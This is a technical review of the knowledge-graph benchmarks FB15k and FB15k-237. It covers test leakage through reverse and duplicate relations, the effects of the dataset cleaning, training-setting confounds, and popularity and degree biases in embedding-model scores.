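A relation between 100 cities and 12 months has 1,200 possible pairs, so it would qualify as a Cartesian product if the graph held more than 960 of them. By this test, 142 of FB15k's relations are Cartesian products, and about 60% of them come from mediator nodes. The 142 relations contain only 13,038 triples, or 2.2% of the dataset, so they have little effect on an average over all test triples. They matter more when researchers average over relations or examine a model's best results.

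Filtered ranking makes such queries almost trivial. For the query (Tokyo, climate, ?) with January as the hidden answer, the filter removes every other month that the dataset lists for Tokyo. If the dataset lists all twelve months, January is the only month left, and a model just has to rank it above entities that aren't months. On this relation, TransE's Hits@1 is 3.3% in the raw setting, which keeps the other months as candidates, and 83.3% in the filtered setting.

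Once the formula has identified a Cartesian product relation, a program can predict, without embeddings, that every head in S_r links to every tail in O_r. Akrami and colleagues tried this on nine such relations and report an average Hits@10 of 98.3%, compared with 96.3% for TransE. By filtered MRR, the simple method was better on five of the nine relations, TransE was better on three, including the city–climate relation (.90 against .83), and the two tied on one.

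### When a correct guess counts as an error

These comparisons depend on the closed-world assumption, under which any triple missing from the dataset counts as false, even if it is true.

Suppose FB15k lists only nine of the twelve months for some city, and the test hides one of them. The filter removes the other eight listed months. The three unlisted months stay in the ranking as wrong answers, although the city certainly has a climate in them. A program that knows the relation is a Cartesian product gives all four remaining months the same score. If ties are broken at random, the expected Hits@1 is 25% and the expected reciprocal rank is

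$$\frac{1}{4}\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{4}\right)\approx 0.52$$

All four predictions are true. A model that had learned which months Freebase's contributors tended to enter would score higher despite having learned less about climates.

Akrami and colleagues rescored the simple method with the May 2013 Freebase snapshot as the list of known facts, so that the filter could also remove true triples missing from FB15k. The biggest change was on the relation that links dietary restrictions to compatible ingredients, where Hits@1 rose from 25% to 53% and MRR from .43 to .60. On the other eight relations, MRR rose by .04 at most. The correction is only partial, because Freebase was incomplete too. They also conclude that the method does better than TransE "especially" under this wider filter, but the comparison is not quite fair, because they report TransE's scores only under the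 narrower one.

The closed-world problem affects every kind of relation, but it is easiest to see with Cartesian product relations, because a method that recognizes one will predict many missing triples at once, and nearly all of them will be true.

### The 2015 experiment

Toutanova and Chen presented the first strong evidence that FB15k was too easy at a workshop in July 2015, two years after the dataset came out. They wanted to compare embedding models with a model whose evidence anyone can read off the graph. Their observed-features model works out a candidate's score from yes-or-no questions about the training triples, which fall into two groups:

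- **Link features** ask whether the two entities already share a link. One kind checks whether another relation r′ runs from the head to the tail, and the other whether a relation r′ runs from the tail back to the head. Each combination of r′ with the relation being predicted has its own feature.
- **Node features** record which entity fills the head or the tail position of the relation. They let the model learn, for example, that "United States" is a common answer for nationality.

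A candidate's score is the sum of the learned weights of its active features. For the query (A Room with a View, film/directed_by, ?), the triple (James Ivory, director/film, A Room with a View) activates the feature that pairs the reverse of "director/film" with "film/directed_by". Because the two relations occur together throughout the training set, this feature gets a high weight, and Ivory ranks first. The model doesn't represent similarity between films or directors, and it can't follow a path of two or more links.

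Toutanova and Chen trained this model and their embedding models with the same objective, which rewards a model for giving the correct entity a high probability compared with 200 randomly chosen wrong ones. The results on FB15k, alongside some earlier published scores, were:

| Model | MRR | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|
| TransE, earlier result | .320 | .539 |
| DistMult, earlier result | .360 | .577 |
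| DistMult, trained by Toutanova and Chen | .555 | .797 |
| Node features only | .216 | .324 |
| Link features only | .779 | .804 |
| Link and node features | .822 | .870 |

The observed-features model beat the embedding models by a wide margin. DistMult put the correct answer in the top ten almost as often as the link features did, but ranked it first much less often. Limiting the candidates to entities of a suitable type raised DistMult's MRR to .631 and hardly changed the score of the combined features, which stayed at .82.

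Larger embeddings were not an easy fix for DistMult either. With the type limits in place, its MRR was .352 with 10 dimensions, .558 with 100 and .631 with 500. Toutanova and Chen weren't surprised that the simple features worked, since so many test pairs were already linked in training. They were more surprised that the embedding models had not learned the same thing, even with hundreds of dimensions per entity.

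### Why some papers report 81% leakage and others 70%

Toutanova and Chen reported that 80.9% of FB15k's test triples were "linked" in training. Later papers presented this as a figure for reverse relations. Dettmers and colleagues wrote that FB15k has 81% test leakage "as inverse relations", and Akrami, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Embedding-Based Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, repeated that the inverse triples of 81% of the test triples were in the training set. In 2020, Akrami and colleagues counted the reverse triples themselves and got 70.3%.

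Both numbers can be right because they measure different things. Toutanova and Chen counted a test triple (h, r, t) as linked if any training triple had the same two entities, in either order and with any relation. Akrami and colleagues counted it only if the training set contained the specific reverse given in Freebase's "reverse_property" list. The first count includes everything in the second, plus test triples whose entities are connected in some other way.

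The gap is about 6,260 test triples. Duplicates and reverse duplicates can account for at most 4,548 of them (2,701 + 1,847), and probably fewer, since some of those triples also have an official reverse and are already in the 70.3%. In the remaining triples, at least about 1,700, the entities are linked in some looser way. Toutanova and Chen give the example that a person who lives in a city is also likely to work there. That is reasonable evidence for a prediction, and an editor might easily have entered the home but not the workplace.

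The 70.3% figure is therefore the better measure of leakage through reverse triples, while 80.9% is closer to an upper limit on what a method can get from direct links alone. The link features nearly reached that limit, with a Hits@10 of 80.4%. The distinction matters little on WN18, where the two counts are 94.0% and 93.2%.

### What the redundancy did to the scores

Akrami and colleagues compared their overlap rule, which copies answers between matching relations, with the rule miner AMIE and with embedding models that they trained on FB15k:

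| Method | Hits@1 on FB15k |
|---|---|
| TransE | 26.9% |
| DistMult | 54.1% |
| ComplEx | 59.5% |
| ConvE | 60.7% |
| Overlap rule | 71.6% |
| TuckER | 72.9% |
| RotatE | 73.8% |
| AMIE | 75.1% |

The overlap rule does slightly better than the 70.3% achieved using Freebase's official list of reverse relations, presumably because it also detects duplicates. The inverse model of Dettmers and colleagues, which detects only inverse relations, reaches 65.8%.

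The more recent embedding models, TuckER and RotatE, beat the rule, so FB15k measures something beyond what the rule captures. But they lead by only one to two percentage points, even though the rule cannot make a prediction when the two entities lack a matching link.

The scores also vary greatly with the kind of relation. Akrami and colleagues broke down ConvE's results on the test set:

| Kind of relation | Relations in the test set | ConvE's MRR |
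|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 798 | .720 |
| Duplicate or reverse duplicate | 118 | .948 |
| Cartesian product | 78 | .881 |
| All others | 106 | .444 |

Duplicate relations may score higher than reverse relations because their test triples are more likely to have a copy in training. If a test triple's only copy is its reverse, there is an 82% chance that the copy is in training. If the same fact appears four times, as two duplicate relations and the reverse of each, a test triple has three copies, and the chance that at least one is in training is over 99%.

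A model's score on FB15k is therefore mostly an average over easy relations, and a higher score does not necessarily mean better predictions on the other relations. When Akrami and colleagues looked at individual triples, ConvE ranked the correct answer first for 64.3% of queries on the redundant triples and 37.3% on the rest.

The same redundancy explains much of the apparent progress from TransE to its successors. Akrami and colleagues found that 95.2% of the FB15k test triples on which DistMult beat TransE for Hits@1 had a reverse or duplicate in the training set. The share for ComplEx was 95.0%. For MRR, the shares were 85.9% for DistMult and 84.7% for ComplEx.

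These figures are more informative than those for WN18, because only 70% to 78% of FB15k test triples have a reverse or duplicate in training, depending on how much the categories overlap. For DistMult and ComplEx, the share of the Hits@1 gain that comes from such triples is well above that range, so these models improved on TransE mainly by copying more accurately. For ConvE, RotatE and TuckER, the share of the MRR gain is 78% to 79%, about what a random selection of triples would give, so the evidence against them comes mostly from Hits@1, where the share is 91% to 94%.

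Training settings also complicate these comparisons. DistMult's MRR on FB15k rose from .360 in its early published results to .555 in Toutanova and Chen's experiment and .654 in the results that Dettmers and colleagues list, with no change to its scoring formula. Toutanova and Chen attribute their improvement to longer embeddings and a different training objective. TransE's Hits@1 was 26.9% when Akrami and colleagues ran it and 49% when Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues ran it with different software. Some of the gap between old and new models on FB15k came only from how well each learned to copy, and better training could close it.

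These problems also occur in the full Freebase. Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues trained five models on two full-scale versions of Freebase that keep the mediator nodes. One has 244 million triples, and the other has 134 million because it keeps only one direction of each reversed pair. They scored relations that have a reverse in the original Freebase separately from those that don't.

| Model | No reverse in Freebase: MRR after removal | No reverse in Freebase: MRR before removal | Reverse in Freebase: MRR after removal | Reverse in Freebase: MRR before removal |
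|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | .72 | .75 | .56 | .89 |
| DistMult | .65 | .70 | .60 | .94 |
| ComplEx | .67 | .69 | .61 | .94 |
| TransR | .66 | .75 | .63 | .94 |
| RotatE | .67 | .73 | .74 | .96 |

The relations without a reverse act as a control group. Removing reverse triples lowered scores on these relations by .02 to .09, and on relations that had a reverse by .22 to .34. Merely having fewer training triples can't explain a difference that large. Over all relations, the five models scored .88 to .94 with the reverse triples and .57 to .73 without them, so the leak also hid most of the differences between the models.

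Shirvani-Mahdavi and colleagues recommend leaving reverse triples out altogether. Toutanova and Chen had already removed them in 2015, when they cut FB15k's 1,345 relations to 237.

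## FB15k-237: what the first cleaned dataset removed and what it left

Toutanova and Chen removed facts from FB15k until no direct link between two entities in the training set could answer a test query. They wanted a dataset in which trivial facts, such as reversed copies, are already filled in and only facts that need real inference remain to predict. The cleaning removed the direct leak, and most models' scores fell by about half. But its last step also deleted legitimate evidence, and early comparisons on the new dataset ranked the models differently, partly because of poor training.

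### From 1,345 relations to 237

The construction has four steps:

1. Keep only the 401 relations that occur most often in FB15k.
2. Compare the entity pairs of every two relations, once as they stand and once with the pairs of one relation turned around. If at least 97% of the pairs match, treat the relations as duplicates or as reverses. The relations "award/award_nominee" and "award_nominee/award" matched in this way.
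3. Keep one relation from each matching group. This leaves 237 relations, and the triples of all the others go.
4. Delete every validation and test triple whose head and tail share any link in the training set, in either direction and under any relation.

| | FB15k | FB15k-237 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 14,951 | 14,541 | 97% |
| Relations | 1,345 | 237 | 18% |
| Training triples | 483,142 | 272,115 | 56% |
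| Validation triples | 50,000 | 17,535 | 35% |
| Test triples | 59,071 | 20,466 | 35% |

The table lets us estimate how many test triples step 4 removed. FB15k's split was random, so steps 1 to 3 should have kept the same share of test triples as of training triples, about 56%, which would leave about 33,300. Only 20,466 remain, so step 4 must have deleted about 12,800, or 38% of the test triples that had survived the removal of redundant relations.

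### When a link becomes evidence against an answer

Toutanova and Chen admitted that some of these direct links could exist in a realistic setting, but they deleted the triples anyway to catch trivial cases that the comparison of relations had missed. Akrami and colleagues object that this can throw away useful information. For example, place of birth and place of death share many pairs because many people die in the town where they were born, but neither relation is redundant.

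Suppose the training set contains (Ann, place of birth, Vienna). Step 4 would delete (Ann, place of death, Vienna) from the test set. If Ben was born in Linz and died in Graz, his place of death can stay. So among people whose birthplace is in the training set, the test set includes places of death only for those who died somewhere else. Step 4 does not change the training set, which still contains people who died where they were born. A model can learn from them that the birthplace is a good guess for the place of death, but on the test set this guess is always wrong for people whose birthplace is in the training set.

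For every relation, an entity that shares a training link with the entity in a test query can't be the correct answer, because step 4 would have deleted the triple. Filtered ranking removes such an entity only if it is a known answer under the same relation. Otherwise it stays in the list as a wrong but often plausible answer.

The first scores on the dataset show this effect. Toutanova and Chen ran their observed-features model on FB15k and on the new dataset, limiting the candidates to entities of a suitable type:

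| Model | MRR on FB15k | MRR on FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| Link features only | .791 | .063 |
| Link and node features | .821 | .226 |
| Node features only | .217 | .235 |
| DistMult | .631 | .253 |

Link features could no longer identify correct answers. Adding them to the node features lowered the MRR from .235 to .226, probably because they still raised the scores of linked entities. The node features, which measure only how common an answer is, scored close to DistMult.

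Toutanova and Chen originally used text to replace some of the missing links. They searched 200 million sentences from the web for pairs of entities that occur together and added 6.6 million text-based links to the training graph. About 23% of the test pairs had at least one such sentence. Adding the text raised the MRR of their best combined model from .231 to .391 on those pairs and from .268 to .293 overall. Akrami and colleagues and most others who compare embedding models use only the graph, so they test on questions without direct links or the text meant to replace some of them.

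### What the cleaning missed

Two relations that overlap by slightly less than the 97% threshold both stay in the dataset. For example, the duplicate football-position relations in FB15k would not match because their overlap is only 87% on one side. Akrami and colleagues also point out that Toutanova and Chen inferred the reverse relations from overlap, although Freebase had an exact list. Step 4 limits the effect of these mistakes because it deletes a test triple with a copy in training whether or not anyone has identified the two relations as redundant. Models still learn to copy between relations from the redundancy left in the training set, but copying cannot raise their test scores.

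Cartesian product relations, which link every head in one set to every tail in another, are a different matter. They are neither duplicates nor reverses, so no step looks for them. Among the 12 relations on which ConvE had its highest MRR, Akrami and colleagues found three:

| Relation | Test triples | MRR of five embedding models |
|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games to the medals awarded there | 16 | 1.00 for all |
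| Food to the nutrients it contains | 105 | .72 to .83 |
| City to the months in which it has a climate | 60 | .77 to .98 |

Together these are 181 triples, less than 1% of the test set, so they hardly change the overall average. They matter to anyone who averages by relation or uses a model's best relations to show what it has learned.

The cuts also left some entities without any training data. According to the documentation for *load_fb15k_237*, a function in the AmpliGraph library for embedding models, 29 entities in the test set never occur in training. An embedding model can't learn anything about these entities, so it can only guess. They appear in 28 test triples, about 0.14% of the test set, which is too few to change a comparison unless two models score almost the same.

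### How far the scores fell

Methods that rely only on copying score close to zero on FB15k-237. The inverse model of Dettmers and colleagues has an MRR of .010, and the Hits@1 of the overlap rule of Akrami and colleagues fell from 71.6% on FB15k to 1.1%. The remaining accuracy may come from copies in the validation set, since step 4 compares test triples only with the training set.

Akrami and colleagues also ran the embedding models and the rule miner AMIE on both datasets. Each row below uses the same software for both, which matters because the paper itself sometimes mixes implementations:

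| Model | MRR on FB15k | MRR on FB15k-237 | Fall | Hits@10 on FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | .391 | .288 | 26% | 47.5% |
| DistMult | .423 | .238 | 44% | 41.8% |
| ComplEx | .516 | .249 | 52% | 42.3% |
| ConvE | .698 | .305 | 56% | 48.1% |
| RotatE | .791 | .337 | 57% | 53.2% |
| TuckER | .790 | .355 | 55% | 53.9% |
| AMIE (rules) | .797 | .308 | 61% | 47.7% |

AMIE has the best MRR on FB15k, but its MRR drops the most on the cleaned dataset, as expected of a method that explicitly finds reverse relations. It still beats four of the six embedding models on FB15k-237. It has the best MRR on 49 of the 224 relations in the test set, compared with 55 for RotatE and 91 for TuckER, counting a tie for every model that shares it.

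The fall isn't a pure measure of leakage, because the training set shrank along with the test set. ConvE had an MRR of .454 on the FB15k test triples without a reverse or duplicate copy but .305 on FB15k-237, so the cleaned dataset is harder than the clean part of the old one. In FB15k, the two entities in a triple without a copy can still be linked in training by a different relation, such as place of birth when the test triple gives place of death, and the model has almost 80% more training triples to learn from.

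### Did the ranking change because of the data or the training?

Akrami and colleagues claim that progress since TransE nearly disappears on FB15k-237, which they attribute to the removal of the redundant triples. On FB15k, ComplEx reaches a Hits@10 of 83.2%, compared with 62.4% for TransE. On FB15k-237, ComplEx drops to 42.3%, behind the older TransE at 47.5%.

Part of the contrast comes from the software. The 83.2% is from the code that ComplEx's developers released, and the 42.3% is from a different package, called OpenKE. In OpenKE, ComplEx scored 72.7% on FB15k. A fairer test would use well-trained versions of both models on both datasets. Rossi and colleagues trained 16 embedding models, using their developers' settings where these existed and otherwise adjusting settings by hand. For TransE and ComplEx they got:

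| Model | MRR on FB15k | MRR on FB15k-237 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | .628 | .310 | 51% |
| ComplEx | .848 | .349 | 59% |

When both models are well trained, ComplEx's lead over TransE shrinks from .220 on FB15k to .039 on FB15k-237, so cleaning the data removed about four fifths of it. Akrami and colleagues found ComplEx behind TransE on FB15k-237, but that further change came from the training. Their ComplEx scored .100 below the better-trained version on that dataset, while their TransE scored only .022 below. Their TransE's modest 26% fall was also misleading, because it had scored so poorly on FB15k. When well trained, TransE falls by about half, like the other models.

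Kadlec, Bajgar and Kleindienst (2017), in *Knowledge Base Completion*, had already shown how much training settings matter on FB15k. They changed only the settings and training objective of DistMult, one of the simplest models. Their best version, with 512 numbers per entity, 2,000 false triples for each true one, and batches of 2,048 examples, reached an MRR of .798, compared with .35 in the first published results. This puts DistMult level with TuckER and RotatE in the table by Akrami and colleagues. Hits@10 differed by about 14 percentage points between the smallest and largest batch sizes they tried, with no other change. They concluded that it was unclear whether newer models were better or just better tuned.

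But Kadlec and colleagues tested only on FB15k and WN18, so their result does not separate better learning from better copying. FB15k-237 offers a rough check. In *You Can Teach an Old Dog New Tricks!*, Ruffinelli, Broscheit and Gemulla (2020) retuned five models on it and compared the results with each model's first published score. DistMult rose from .241 to .343, a gain of .102, compared with about .45 for Kadlec and colleagues on FB15k. The starting points differ, but most of the gain on FB15k probably came from DistMult copying more accurately.

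Ruffinelli and colleagues searched systematically. For each combination of training method and objective that a model supports, they tried 30 settings spread evenly over a large range of possibilities. They then ran 20 more trials near the best settings so far, trained five copies of the winner, and kept the copy that did best on the validation set. The table puts their results beside those of the other studies, all as MRR on FB15k-237:

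| Model | First published | Akrami and colleagues | Rossi and colleagues | Ruffinelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvE | .325 | .305 | .305 | .339 |
| TransE | .294 | .288 | .310 | .313 |
| RESCAL | .270 | not run | not run | .357 |
| ComplEx | .247 | .249 | .349 | .348 |
| DistMult | .241 | .238 | .313 | .343 |

In the first published scores, ConvE ranked first and TransE second. After retuning, they ranked fourth and fifth, and RESCAL ranked first. RESCAL dates from 2011, two years before FB15k. It represents each relation as a full matrix, and DistMult and ComplEx are restricted versions of it. Its retuned score of .357 nearly matches the .358 published for TuckER in 2019. Retuning also cut the gap between the best and worst of the five models from .084 to .044.

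TransE may have had a slight disadvantage because it supports only two of the combinations, so it got 60 settings in the first round of the search, while each of the others got 210. Still, its score is close to the one Rossi and colleagues found with different software, and ComplEx's two scores differ by only .001. Well-trained models give fairly consistent results on this dataset. The early ranking was unusual, and a paper from those years that beat ComplEx or DistMult on FB15k-237 by .05 may have beaten only an undertrained version of the model.

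Model size also affects results. Ruffinelli and colleagues list an MRR of .370 for a very large 2018 version of ComplEx, higher than the MRR of any model they trained themselves.

### What supports a prediction without direct links

With direct links removed, a model has to rely on indirect evidence, such as composition. For example, a person's birthplace and the country it lies in together suggest the person's nationality.

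TransE can represent this easily. If **r₁** leads from the person to the city and **r₂** from the city to the country, the two steps add up:

$$\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{r}_1\approx\mathbf{x},\quad \mathbf{x}+\mathbf{r}_2\approx\mathbf{t}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathbf{h}+(\mathbf{r}_1+\mathbf{r}_2)\approx\mathbf{t}$$

TransE only needs to make the vector for nationality close to **r₁** + **r₂**. In ComplEx, high scores for the two steps do not guarantee a high score for the combined relation. Yet well-trained ComplEx beats TransE on FB15k-237, so the ranking there can't simply measure how well a model's formula suits composition.

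Rossi and colleagues measured how much such paths help in predicting each test triple. They defined a path as a sequence of up to three relations, regardless of the entities it passes through, and allowed steps to run backwards. To weight the paths, they adapted a method that search engines use to match queries with documents, which gives a word more weight if it is frequent in a document and less if it is common across all documents. They treated each relation as a document and each path as a word.

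For each relation r and path p, they counted the training triples of r whose two entities p also connects. Call this number n(r, p). The weight of the path for the relation is then

$$w(r,p)=\frac{n(r,p)}{\sum_x n(r,x)}\times\log_{10}\frac{\text{number of relations}}{\text{number of relations that } p \text{ occurs with}}$$

A test triple gets a list of weights in the same way, from the paths that connect its head to its tail. Its path support is the cosine similarity between this list and its relation's list. The similarity is 0 if the lists share no paths and 1 if their weights are in the same proportions.

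Their worked example has four relations: "nationality", "works in", "born in" and "located in". The path "born in, then located in" connects the entities of two nationality triples, and "works in" directly connects those of one. The first path also occurs with "works in", so it occurs with two of the four relations, while "works in" occurs with only one. The weights for nationality are

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\log_{10}\tfrac{4}{2}\approx 0.20 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{3}\log_{10}\tfrac{4}{1}\approx 0.20$$

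For the relation "works in", the two-step path has a weight of 0.15, and the direct link "nationality" has a weight of 0.30.

Now suppose Harry was born in a city in Canada, and the test set contains both (Harry, nationality, Canada) and (Harry, works in, Canada). Only the two-step path connects Harry to Canada, so the list for either test triple has a single entry. The cosine similarity reduces to that path's share of the length of the relation's list:

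$$\text{nationality: } \frac{0.20}{\sqrt{0.20^2+0.20^2}}\approx 0.71 \qquad \text{works in: } \frac{0.15}{\sqrt{0.15^2+0.30^2}}\approx 0.45$$

The same path supports both facts, but it supports the nationality more strongly because it occurs with nationality more often than with "works in" in the training data.

On the real datasets, nearly all the models predicted triples with more path support more accurately, even though most of them train on single triples rather than paths. When Rossi and colleagues limited the measure to paths of one or two steps, its correlation with accuracy became stronger on FB15k and weaker on FB15k-237. The short paths in FB15k include the reversed copies, which contain nearly all the information a model needs. In FB15k-237, three-step paths are also associated with correct answers.

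They then turned the measure into a predictor of its own, which ranks candidates only by their path support over one or two steps. On a sample of 512 test triples from each dataset, it got these results:

| Dataset | MRR | Hits@1 | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k | .559 | 50.5% | 67.4% |
| FB15k-237 | .153 | 10.5% | 25.0% |

On FB15k-237, one-step paths can't lead to the correct answer, so everything in the second row comes from two-step paths. These have some predictive value, but they score less than half as high as a well-trained embedding model and below the .235 that Toutanova and Chen got from node features.

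Rossi and colleagues found that a considerable share of FB15k-237 test triples have little support from paths of any length, with scores below 0.1. They think the cleaning is probably responsible, because deleting facts breaks the paths that run through them. RSN, a model in their study that learns directly from paths, had an MRR of .777 on FB15k, close to RotatE and TuckER, but .280 on FB15k-237, below TransE. Removing direct links was supposed to leave questions that require reasoning over several facts, but for many of these questions the graph no longer contains the necessary facts.

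Rules are still competitive with embedding models. AnyBURL, which samples paths from the training graph and generalizes them into rules, had an MRR of .324 in the same study, above TransE and ConvE and below ComplEx and TuckER. It learned its rules in 1,000 seconds, while some embedding models took days to train. The developers of LibKGE, the software used in the retuning study, also describe rule-based systems such as AnyBURL as a competitive alternative.

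### An average over very different questions

Scores on FB15k-237 vary greatly depending on whether the query asks for the head or the tail. Akrami and colleagues grouped the relations by how many heads go with each tail and how many tails go with each head. About 21% of the test triples belong to many-to-one relations such as nationality, where many people share a country and most people have one. On these relations, TuckER ranks the correct answer in the top ten 87.8% of the time when the query asks for the tail (a person's nationality) and 21.5% of the time when it asks for a head (a person with a given nationality). The other embedding models and AMIE score 76% to 87% on tails and 4% to 18% on heads.

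The hard direction is partly an unfair test, because many people who are correct answers for a country are missing from the dataset and count as errors. In the easy direction there may be only a few dozen plausible answers, and some are much more common than others. An overall Hits@10 of about 50% therefore does not mean that a model finds a typical missing fact half the time.

### How researchers use it now

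FB15k-237 remains a standard test. *KG20C & KG20C-QA*, which presents a new dataset of scientific papers and authors, describes FB15k-237 and WN18RR as "dominant in benchmarking" and treats them as models of rigorous datasets without leakage. The new dataset is stricter than these in one respect, since every entity in its validation and test sets also occurs in training. The paper takes low baseline scores, with a best MRR of .230, as a sign that the dataset is difficult and far from saturated. FB15k-237 is a reason to be careful with that inference, because its low scores come partly from the deletion of good evidence during cleaning and from questions with many correct answers that the dataset doesn't list.

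## Common answers: how far popularity alone can go

In FB15k-237 a model can no longer copy an answer from a reversed triple, but for many of the remaining questions, one answer is nearly always right. For example, one relation gives the currency of a film's budget, and 1,164 of its 1,210 training triples name the US dollar, as do 146 of its 151 test triples. A program that always answers "US dollar" gets 96.7% of these tail queries right. Rossi and colleagues, who found this example in their 2021 study of bias, report that the models they tested always ranked the dollar first when it was correct and never found the correct currency when it was not the dollar, so the models did no better than the constant guess on this relation.

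Toutanova and Chen's node features give an idea of how far guessing common answers goes on the whole dataset. When a query leaves out the tail, the feature for the known head adds the same amount to every candidate's score, so the ranking depends only on how strongly each candidate is associated with the relation. This popularity baseline has an MRR of .235 on FB15k-237, about two thirds of what well-tuned embedding models reach. The comparison slightly favors the baseline, because Toutanova and Chen ranked only entities of a suitable type.

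### Three kinds of easy query

Rossi and colleagues define three patterns that make a query easy because of how the dataset builders chose the data. The definitions below are for a tail query (h, r, ?) with correct answer t. Head queries work the same way in reverse.

- **Dominant answer** (their Type 1): t is the tail of more than 75% of the relation's training triples. Gender is an example if most people in the dataset are men.
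- **Default answer** (Type 2): the relation allows several tails per head, and more than half of the heads have t among their tails. If most people in the dataset speak English as well as other languages, English is a default answer.
- **Implied relation** (Type 3): the training set contains (h, s, t) for some other relation s, and r also holds for more than half of the pairs that s links. In FB15k, the creator of a TV program is almost always its producer too.

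With T_r as the set of head–tail pairs of relation r and S_r as the set of its heads, the three conditions are

$$\frac{|\{x:(x,r,t)\in \text{train}\}|}{|T_r|}>0.75 \qquad \frac{|\{x:(x,r,t)\in \text{train}\}|}{|S_r|}>0.5 \qquad \frac{|T_s\cap T_r|}{|T_s|}>0.5$$

The first two fractions differ only in the denominator. Suppose 100 people each speak English and two other languages. English accounts for 100 of the 300 triples, too few to be a dominant answer, but it is a default answer because all 100 people speak it.

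An implied relation is closer to leakage than to popularity. It is a looser, one-sided version of the duplicate test that Akrami and colleagues used. It can't occur in FB15k-237, where no test triple has a direct link in training. The other two patterns survived the cleaning:

| | FB15k | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|
| Test queries | 118,142 | 40,932 |
| Dominant answer | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| Default answer | 8.0% | 5.5% |
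| Implied relation | 14.2% | 0% |
| At least one of these | 21.3% | 9.8% |

Dominant answers make up a larger share of the cleaned dataset than of the original.

Rossi and colleagues give the affected share of FB15k queries as 26.7% in their text but 21.3% in their table. The table must be right, since removing all the affected queries leaves 93,005 of 118,142. The figure in the text is higher than even 24.7%, the total for the three patterns if no query had more than one. Their count for default answers on FB15k-237 also looks like a misprint. It implies 4,450 affected queries, more than the 4,020 affected by any pattern, while the 5.5% printed beside it implies about 2,250.

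### What the easy queries add to a score

To measure the effect on scores, Rossi and colleagues dropped the affected queries without retraining the models, as they had done with the mirrored queries in WN18. The table gives the MRR on FB15k-237 for five of their nine models. The last column is the approximate MRR on the dropped queries, calculated from the other figures.

| Model | All queries | Without dominant answers | Without default answers | Without either | On the dropped queries |
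|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplEx | .367 | .338 | .337 | .306 | .93 |
| AnyBURL (rules) | .353 | .324 | .322 | .290 | .93 |
| TuckER | .352 | .323 | .322 | .290 | .92 |
| TransE | .310 | .280 | .282 | .249 | .87 |
| RSN | .280 | .247 | .249 | .214 | .89 |

Queries with a dominant answer make up less than a tenth of the total but account for about a quarter of ComplEx's MRR and almost a third of its Hits@1. Without them, its Hits@1 falls from .272 to .205. These queries are very easy. A popularity baseline would rank every dominant answer first, because no other answer can have more than a quarter of the relation's triples.

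On FB15k the same procedure removes twice the share of queries but lowers ComplEx's MRR only from .855 to .824 and TransE's from .628 to .577. Rossi and colleagues attribute these small drops to reverse triples, which keep most of the remaining queries easy. On YAGO3-10 most models lose more than half of their MRR, mainly because of implied relations.

Rossi and colleagues worry that test sets like these favor the models most prone to bias, but their results on FB15k-237 show little sign of it. ComplEx leads TransE by .057 both before and after the removal, and the order of the nine models hardly changes. The common answers raise every model's score by a similar amount, which makes the absolute numbers misleading but doesn't distort the comparison between these models.

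Dropping the easy queries also distorts the scores. Once the 146 dollar films are gone, the only currency questions left are the five with a different answer, so the best guess, the dollar, is always wrong. FB15k-237's construction caused the same problem for places of death. The effect on the average should be small here, because the exceptions to a dominant answer are at most about a third as numerous as the cases that follow it. But the scores without the easy queries slightly understate how well the models handle ordinary facts.

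### Skew in the entities

The currency relation is an extreme case of a general imbalance. Rossi and Matinata, in *Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2020), found that fewer than 15% of the entities in the standard datasets cover more than 80% of the facts. In FB15k, the United States alone appears in about 2% of all triples, and it is the answer to most of the test triples about nationality.

Researchers trained TransE and DistMult on FB15k and compared the results with how often each entity occurs in training. For entities with up to about 1,000 mentions, which is nearly all of them, predictions improved with more mentions. The two models had almost the same overall Hits@10, 75.7% for TransE and 74.0% for DistMult, but DistMult did much better on rare entities and TransE on the few very common ones. DistMult is therefore the better choice for a user who cares about rare entities, which the overall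 scores don't show. The researchers did little tuning, so these results may not hold for better-trained versions of the models.

They explain this by the positions of entities in the trained TransE model, where entities with many triples tend to lie far from their nearest neighbors. The United States is isolated, while Washington and New York lie in a crowded area. For the query (Washington, capital of, ?), a vector roughly near the United States is enough. The reverse question requires a much more precise vector, because a small error could put it closer to New York than to Washington.

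They also calculated how many entities account for 80% of each model's Hits@10. On FB15k it was 24.1% of entities for TransE and 28.5% for DistMult. On WN18 it was only 9.87% and 11.6%, which they call an even more extreme situation. But WN18 has 10,000 test queries and 40,943 entities, so most entities are never the answer to a test query. TransE succeeded on 8,137 of the queries, and 80% of that is about 6,510. Even if each of those had a different entity as its answer, they would cover only 16% of all entities. Most of the apparent concentration on WN18 therefore comes from the small test set.

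In another experiment, they deleted the 100 entities with the most triples from both the training and test sets and retrained TransE. Hits@10 rose from 75.7% to 80.6% and MRR from .49 to .53, though both should have fallen if the model depended on these entities. Rossi and Matinata see this as a possible sign of overfitting to the common entities, whose removal may leave more room for the others. They also offer a simpler explanation, which seems at least as likely. Deleting the United States removes the easy question of a person's nationality, but also the very hard question of which person is American.

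### Which count matters

In a knowledge-graph query, "degree" can refer to the known entity or the unknown one, and it can count triples with the query's relation or triples with other relations. Shomer, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Degree Bias in Embedding-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*, separated these counts. They rewrote every head query as a tail query by adding a reversed relation, so that the answer is always a tail. Then they grouped the test queries of FB15k-237 by different counts from the training set and compared TuckER's MRR across the groups.

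The degree of the answer mattered much more than the degree of the known entity. Within the answer's degree, one part did most of the work, which they call the tail-relation degree:

$$d_{t,r}=|\{x:(x,r,t)\in\text{train}\}|$$

This is the number of training triples in which the answer occurs with the relation in the query. When they held it within a narrow range, the answer's triples with other relations made little difference. TuckER's MRR rises steeply with this count on FB15k-237, and also on two datasets from other knowledge graphs:

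| Tail-relation degree of the answer | FB15k-237 | NELL-995 | CoDEx-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .104 | .370 | .100 |
| 1 to 9 | .147 | .582 | .083 |
| 10 to 49 | .385 | .692 | .352 |
| 50 or more | .714 | .906 | .639 |

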